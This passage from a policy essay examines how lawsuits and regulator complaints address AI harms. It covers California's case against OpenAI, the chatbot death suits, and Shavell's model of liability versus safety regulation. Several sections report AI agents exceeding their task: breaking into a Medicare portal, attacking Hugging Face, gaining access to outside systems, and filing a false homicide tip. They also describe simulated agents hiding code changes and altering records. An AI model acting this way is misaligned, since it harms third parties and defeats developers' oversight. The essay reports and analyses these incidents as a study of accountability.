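California eventually sued OpenAI, but under much older laws. On 30 September, Attorney General Rob Bonta demanded evidence from the company as part of an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He filed suit on 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible for the attack.

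The heading of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. The attorney general argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising close monitoring and secure test environments while ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. Like the Midas Project, the attorney general judges the company by its own published statements. This argument does not require an injury that meets SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

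Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure the public did not have before the case. OpenAI had disclosed only 27 such incidents. The attorney general also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The company had supplied mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Even after a subpoena, a court may have to order OpenAI to hand over the rest.

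The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, plus any profits from the alleged violations. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted each misled customer instead, 100,000 customers would bring the total to $500 million. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum.

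Several other states subpoenaed OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT's users, according to *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026). A group of 15 states demanded answers about the July breach (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Texas, Florida and another group of states have sued over ChatGPT's safety for users, especially children. When Florida asked for a temporary injunction in September, it cited an Axios article on undisclosed incidents.

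No lead authority can hold up state cases the way Ireland's can under the GDPR. If California stops pursuing a company, Texas can continue. Most attorneys general are elected, so they have the motive that McCubbins and Schwartz ascribed to members of Congress, to act on what voters already care about. But a company may face several contradictory orders over the same product.

### The chatbot death lawsuits

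Families who believe that a chatbot contributed to a death have gone straight to court. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, along with its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself that February after months of intimate conversations with one of the company's chatbots.

Garcia's lawyers relied mainly on product liability. They argued that the app was a defective product because its design encouraged emotional dependence in children, and that the company had failed to warn parents. They added claims for negligence, wrongful death and deceptive practices. Character.AI replied that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution.

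In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims against Character.AI and Google proceed. She declined at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also held that the app could be a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, so no higher court had to decide whether the judge was right. They did not publish the terms.

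The parents of Adam Raine, the student whose case preceded the FTC's 2025 inquiry, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their suit combined similar product claims with a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, yet the company never ended the conversations. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had broken its terms of use. Other families also sued, and by June 2026 OpenAI faced a suit over a teenager's fatal overdose, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026).

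Both companies changed their products while these cases were pending. OpenAI introduced parental controls five weeks after the Raines sued, including alerts to parents if a teenager appears to be in acute distress. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations in November 2025. The companies were also under pressure from the FTC, Congress and state attorneys general, who were asking about harms the families had reported. Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that Bonta said he was "encouraged" after discussing the Raine case with OpenAI's chief executive.

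California's legislators responded with a law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for when users mention suicide. Unlike SB 53, it lets anyone injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

### Compared with Europe

American cases have often moved faster than European complaints about AI, although an emergency order can be faster than either.

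| Action | Started | First visible result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's case against ChatGPT | March 2023 | Temporary ban | 10 days |
| The Raines' lawsuit | August 2025 | Parental controls | 5 weeks |
| Garcia's lawsuit | October 2024 | Ruling that most claims could proceed | 7 months |
| noyb's complaint for Holmen | March 2025 | None by November 2026 | 20 months or more |

The first result in a lawsuit may not be final, though. In 2000, local governments in California sued makers of lead paint for public nuisance, and the case ended 19 years later in a $305 million settlement. OpenAI can also afford to defend itself for that long.

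American lawyers often take injury cases for a share of the award, and the losing side does not normally pay the winner's legal costs. A family with no savings can therefore sue one of the world's richest companies, whereas a European organisation usually has to budget for the other side's lawyers. The arrangement works less well for small losses. A lawyer would not sue over a misleading cookie banner on behalf of one visitor unless the claim could be combined with thousands of similar ones.

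Discovery, which lets plaintiffs demand evidence from the company they sue, may be the largest difference from Europe in AI cases. Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination, saying that employers using its recruitment software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 a federal court in California allowed other applicants over 40 to join his age discrimination claim, and it later ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched on certain AI features. A European applicant who files an access request gets her own data but no such list. The public may still learn little, because courts can seal documents and a settlement usually ends discovery.

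All this requires someone with an injury that a court will recognise. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to another business could claim damages for this in federal court. It found that the false information in the other 6,332 people's files had not caused them concrete harm. Under the GDPR, each of them could have complained to an authority without proving any damage. State courts can be less strict, but California's Unfair Competition Law requires a private claimant to have lost money or property. That requirement may be an obstacle for the public interest law group that sued OpenAI in September over the attack on Hugging Face, and it would stop almost anyone who wanted to sue a developer for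 skipping a safety test.

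## Which AI harms complaints catch and which they miss

American courts will usually hear a claim only from someone with an injury. But many injured people never complain, and some of the worst dangers of AI would injure nobody until it was too late to prevent them. How well complaints work against a harm depends on whether the victim knows about it, whether she can trace its cause, whether her loss is large enough to act on, whether a legal rule fits, and whether anyone can still undo the harm when the complaint arrives.

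| Harm | Does a victim know? | Can she trace it? | Is her loss large enough? | Does a rule fit? | Can anyone undo it? | Do complaints catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements about a person | If she sees the answer | Yes, if she keeps a record | Often | Yes, the GDPR's accuracy rule | Partly | Yes, but slowly |
| Sexual deepfakes | Usually | Often to a platform, less often to the maker | Yes | Yes, since December 2026 | Partly, because copies survive | Yes |
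| Biased hiring | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | Yes, but the AI Act's duties start in December 2027 | Partly | Sometimes, with an organisation's help |
| Manipulation of many users | Rarely | Only with the company's data | Rarely | Only if the harm is significant | Only for future users | Rarely |
| Erosion of public information | No single victim | No | No | Barely | Slowly, if at all | Almost never |
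| Concealed model misbehaviour | Rarely | Only from the developer's records | Varies | Unclear | If someone finds it early | Rarely |
| Catastrophic accident or attack | Not beforehand | Perhaps | Yes | Yes, for precautions | No | Not in time |

These entries are judgements, and the rows on manipulation and public information are based on the fewest cases. A single "no" often prevents a useful complaint, much as one share near zero in the chain from harm to complaint keeps the total low.

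### Harms with a victim who can complain

Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself, and it called him a murderer. If a landlord had asked instead, Holmen might have lost a flat without ever knowing why. A victim who sees such an answer knows which product generated it, and the GDPR's accuracy rule fits well enough for an authority to take the case. The developer can delete or block the statement, but it can't make people forget what they have read. The main weakness so far is delay, since Holmen's complaint was still pending after 20 months.

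Sexual deepfakes suit a complaint system best. The victim often finds out because people she knows have seen the image, and the harm is clear without statistics. The AI Act's new ban covers the systems that generate such images, so she also needs to know which system made hers. That was easy with Grok, whose images appeared on X, but a picture that colleagues pass around may carry no trace of its origin. The quick response to the Grok images is only partial evidence that complaints work, because regulators and lawmakers were reacting largely to press reports.

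A job applicant rejected by an AI hiring tool has lost something valuable, and equality law forbids discrimination. But one rejection does not reveal bias, and few applicants have as much reason to suspect a pattern as Derek Mobley, who sued Workday after more than 100 rejections. To find out, most would need an organisation to test the tool or pool people's data. If an applicant won, the employer could correct the tool and pay her, but someone else would already have the job.

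### Harm that shows only in statistics

In hiring, the loss at least gives each victim a motive to investigate. Diffuse harm affects each person so little that most have no motive to investigate and no way to tell that it has happened to them.

Suppose an AI shopping assistant steers people towards overpriced travel insurance and, to use invented figures, raises the share of its million users who buy it from 10% to 11%. Each of the 10,000 extra buyers loses €30, for a total of €300,000. But 110,000 people bought the insurance, and the chance that the assistant influenced any one of them is only 1 in 11. A buyer's expected loss is therefore less than €3, too little to justify the time a complaint takes. If the loss were €3,000, buyers would have a motive to complain, but they still couldn't tell whether they would have bought the insurance anyway.

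An experiment could reveal it. If the company showed the persuasive assistant to about 15,000 users and a neutral one to another 15,000, it would detect a difference of this size about four times out of five. Companies often compare versions of a product this way before choosing one, so the evidence may already exist, and an authority, unlike a buyer, can demand it.

Organisations such as noyb can more easily deal with harms that give each person little reason to complain than with harms that leave little evidence. For example, noyb's software could scan for cookie banners because anyone could see them, but a chatbot may try to persuade each user differently, which is harder for outsiders to detect.

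The law is also harder to apply. The AI Act bans manipulation only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to do so. The company would argue that €30 is not significant. A complainant could answer that the ban also protects groups and that a recital of the Act mentions harm that accumulates over time. It is uncertain, though, whether small losses to many different people add up to significant harm. The Digital Services Act avoids this problem for the largest platforms, which must assess systemic risks even if no individual has suffered much, but a complaint does not oblige the Commission to open a case about those risks.

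The erosion of public information is even harder to catch through complaints, because no individual reader loses anything of her own. Suppose cheap AI-written articles gradually make readers distrust all news, including accurate reports. A reader could complain about one unlabelled video, and the publisher might add a label, but that would barely affect the overall problem. Many of the articles would be legal, since the AI Act requires no label on AI-written text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Researchers would have to track readers' trust for years to detect the damage, and even then they might struggle to separate the effect of AI from that of politics or social media. The closest legal rule is the platforms' duty to assess their effects on public debate and elections.

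More complaints would do little to reveal either of these harms. An authority would learn more from regular surveys, random samples of what platforms show people, and the results of companies' own experiments.

### Incidents that nobody reported to the victims

Some harm stays hidden because only the developer has the evidence. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes simulations in which AI agents altered records, hid a change to computer code or mislabelled a transcript. A customer whose agent did this successfully would believe it had done the job properly and would see no reason to complain.

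In two real incidents in 2026, the affected public bodies learned what had happened only when the developers wrote to them, although there is no sign that the models tried to hide their actions.

| | Medicare portal, Australia | Police tip site, Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 19 June | 18 July |
| Developer finds it | By 12 August | 28 September |
| Developer tells the public body | 10 September | 7 October |
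| The public learns of it | 24 September | 9 October |
| Time from incident to notification | 83 days | 81 days |

The Australian dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released after a senator's request. OpenAI had asked an agent without the usual safeguards of public models to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from Australia's health statistics institute. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

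*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password and reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage, according to *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026).

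OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. It documented the incident by 12 August but waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff there found the message about 36 hours later in a daily inbox check, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. Three other government systems may also have been compromised.

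The Philadelphia incident began when Anthropic told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model claimed to recall seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page did not describe the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic did not know about the tip until finding it in its test logs, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) dates Anthropic's message to the police to 7 October.

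The police had had the false tip since July but found it only after Anthropic contacted them. It was in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). That limited the damage, but a detective who read the tip would have seen an ordinary lead from an anonymous witness. She might have spent days on it, or come to suspect an innocent person, without any reason to complain about an AI company.

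Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems, but a technology company is more likely than the operator of a police tip site to watch its servers closely.

Developers can miss incidents in their own records too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained access to other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed some transcripts and found a fourth case, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no further cases of similar severity.

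No right to complain would have let an outsider carry out that search. The gap in the first search came to light because Anthropic was preparing to let an outside evaluator see its records, which suggests that giving evaluators regular access could uncover incidents that no victim would report.

Even when a company discloses an incident, people may not learn enough to complain. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other incidents on real websites but does not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic said the incidents had minimal impact and that it had notified each government agency involved. Withholding the names is sensible for security, but it means that people who use those websites can't ask whether an incident affected them.

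These are only the incidents that developers found and chose to disclose. They can't show how many others there have been.

### Catastrophic risk

Survivors of a catastrophe would have every reason to complain, but their complaints would come too late to prevent it. Suppose a model can help a criminal group shut down a national power grid. Before an attack, the people who depend on the grid have lost nothing and don't know they are in danger. The best evidence of the danger is in the developer's test results. After an attack, a complaint could lead to a fine, but it could not undo the deaths of patients whose hospital lost power. If the developer had released the model for anyone to download, no authority could withdraw it.

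More complainants might solve a case of biased hiring, but they would not reveal what an AI model is able to do. Even if ten thousand people wrote to the AI Office about the power grid, the office would still have to look at the model's tests to learn about its abilities. Scientific experts who send a qualified alert and employees who report a skipped test can help because they don't have to wait until someone is harmed.

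Complaints and incident reports can help prevent a catastrophe if a smaller accident comes first. The breaches of Hugging Face and the Medicare portal did limited damage, but both showed that agents could go outside the task their developer had set. An authority could use such a case to demand better monitoring before something worse happens. But the first serious accident may be the catastrophic one, and a smaller one helps only if somebody notices it and the authority acts in time.

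### Shavell on lawsuits and safety rules

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explained in general terms why the threat of legal action after an accident fails for both diffuse and catastrophic harm. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) compares two ways to make companies careful. Liability makes a company pay after it has caused harm, while regulation sets the precautions it must take in advance. Which works better depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

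A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), sets out the mathematics. A company spends an amount *x* on care. The chance of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as it spends more, and an accident causes harm *h*. The best outcome for society is the spending that minimises the total cost of care and expected harm:

x + p(x) × h

Under liability, the company pays only if someone sues, which happens with probability *q*, and it can't pay more than its assets, *y*. It therefore minimises a different sum:

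x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

The company behaves as if the harm were only *q* × min(*h*, *y*). The invented examples below show how much this can differ from the real harm for a company with €50 billion in assets.

| Type of harm | Real harm | Chance of a lawsuit | Harm the company takes into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accident | €10 million | 90% | €9 million, or 90% |
| Diffuse harm, €20 to each of 10 million people | €200 million | 1% | €2 million, or 1% |
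| Catastrophe | €5 trillion | 100% | €50 billion, or 1% |

If doubling the spending on precautions halves the chance of an accident, the best level of spending is proportional to the square root of the harm. A company that takes only 1% of the harm into account will then spend a tenth of what it should, making accidents ten times as likely.

Diffuse harm and catastrophe both come out at 1% in this example, but for different reasons. People with small losses rarely sue, and they may be unable to trace the harm to its source. Representative actions can help with diffuse harm by making a lawsuit more likely, but they would not help with the catastrophe, because the company would already have lost everything it had. Lawyers call this the judgment-proof problem, which Shavell also covers in a later survey of accident liability. It can affect large companies too if they can do enough damage.

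Much of Shavell's argument about lawsuits also applies to complaints to a regulator. A company's chance of a fine depends on whether someone complains and whether the authority acts, and the law caps the fine. Under the AI Act, a model developer with a turnover of €10 billion can be fined at most €300 million, however much harm it causes.

In Shavell's model, regulation works better than lawsuits when lawsuits are unlikely or the harm far exceeds a company's assets. But the regulator does not know how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for all, which is too strict for some and too lenient for others. Combining regulation with lawsuits is usually best, because the most dangerous companies then have a reason to do more than the standard requires. If the threat of lawsuits is weak enough, though, adding it to regulation changes nothing.

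The model assumes that somebody knows each part of the risk, which isn't always true of AI. In its basic version, companies know the risks they create. In an extended version, the regulator knows something about the risk that companies don't, and companies that underestimate the risk take even less care. But OpenAI and Anthropic took weeks or months to discover what their own AI models had done, and no regulator knew before them. A standard for AI developers therefore has to include finding out what their models are doing, for instance by monitoring agents while they run, as well as taking precautions against known dangers.

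### Complaints about missing documents and late reports

Safety rules also give complainants something to report before anyone is hurt. A developer that has not published a required document is breaking the law even if its model never causes an accident, so an organisation that can't prove that a model is dangerous can complain about the missing document instead.

Complaints work best when outsiders can see what is missing. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of leaving out risk tiers because the company's promise and its safety reports were both public. Complaints work less well for documents that go only to an authority. From 2 December 2027, for example, certain organisations must assess how a high-risk AI system will affect fundamental rights before they use it, and send the results to a market surveillance authority. The authority could easily list the organisations that had sent nothing,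 but a rejected job applicant would not know whether the employer was one of them.

A missing document is also more useful if careless companies are much more likely than careful ones to lack it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10% of developers are careless about safeguards, and that 60% of them fail to publish a required risk assessment, compared with 10% of careful developers. A missing assessment then raises the chance that a developer is careless from 10% to 40%, which is a good reason to investigate.

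Suppose that complaints about missing assessments become common, so every developer hires people to write assessments. Only 6% of careless developers and 5% of careful ones still fail to publish. A missing assessment now raises the chance that a developer is careless to only 12%. Compliance looks much better, but the safeguards may not have improved. The authority has also lost a way to find the developers that most need its attention.

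The 2026 incidents show how a company can have the right paperwork and still be wrong about what its models are doing. In the four security tests that led to breaches, a configuration error had connected Anthropic's models to the internet, although the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. Anyone who documented those tests at the time would probably, in good faith, have described them as isolated. In Philadelphia, Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. An inspector might well have approved that list without noticing that it did not forbid filling in forms.

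Complaints about late reports are also weaker when no fixed deadline applies. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about a Medicare breach it had already documented, almost twice the 15 days that California's SB 53 allows for reporting critical safety incidents to the state. The breach probably falls outside the law's narrow definition of such incidents, but a similar deadline for notifying victims would have made the delay easy to challenge once the dates were public.

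Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after finding it. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery would not count the 72 days before Anthropic found the tip. It would also put a developer that searches 481 million transcripts at more risk of missing the deadline than one that never looks. Reporting deadlines therefore need to come with a duty to monitor, and the authority has to check that the monitoring works.

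The authority's response matters as much as the subject of the complaint. If the authority closes the case once the company submits the missing assessment, the company learns only to send documents on time. The authority would get more from the complaint by treating the gap as a reason to request the test logs behind the assessment or rerun some of the tests. This follow-up is especially important for catastrophic risk, because a complaint about paperwork may be the only kind that people can file before the harm occurs.

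### Whether complaints displace planned checks

Missing documents are easy to find and AI makes complaints easy to write, so authorities could receive a great many complaints about missing documents. Staff can't carry out inspections while they are answering them. Whether complaints displace planned checks in practice is less certain.

The evidence that complaints displace planned checks is mostly indirect. Complaints prompted most American wage investigations in 2008, and Europe's data protection authorities say they are short of staff, but neither fact shows that authorities would have carried out more planned checks if they had received fewer complaints. They might have had smaller budgets instead. A better test would track authorities before and after a sudden rise in complaints against similar authorities that had no such rise, but published figures on data protection don't yet allow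 this.

Ireland gives a rough idea of the possible scale. Its data protection authority logged 16,160 new cases in 2025 and sent 3,385 of them to its complaint-handling process. If sorting each case took two hours, and each of the 3,385 took another 20, the total would be about 100,000 hours, the work of roughly 62 full-time employees or about a fifth of the authority's staff. The hours per case are guesses, but they suggest that sorting would take about half as much staff time as handling the complaints that remain.

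The Irish authority also opened inquiries of its own while its caseload was growing, including the one into X's use of posts to train Grok, so a heavy load of complaints does not rule out other work. But most of these inquiries followed a news story or a company's announcement, and planned checks are easier to postpone because nobody is waiting for the result. Postponing them can lead to serious harm. For example, if OSHA dropped 100 of its inspections of dangerous workplaces, there would be about 240 more serious injuries over five years, unless the visits that replaced them prevented as many.

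The quality of complaints matters as well as their number. Ireland already receives AI-written submissions that are inaccurate or invalid, and the false tip in Philadelphia shows that a model can generate a false witness statement without anyone asking it to. Stricter filters would save time but might discard genuine reports. OpenAI's warning to Services Australia went to an inbox for tips from the public, where it went unread for a day and a half. Authorities could avoid that delay by giving developers a separate channel for urgent incidents.

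The AI Act requires authorities to do less in response to a complaint than the GDPR does, so they could sort complaints quickly and reserve some staff for planned tests of systems that nobody has complained about. Political pressure may make this difficult, because a complaint about a popular chatbot can bring press coverage and questions from parliament, while few people will notice if the AI Office postpones a test of a model's ability to attack a power grid.
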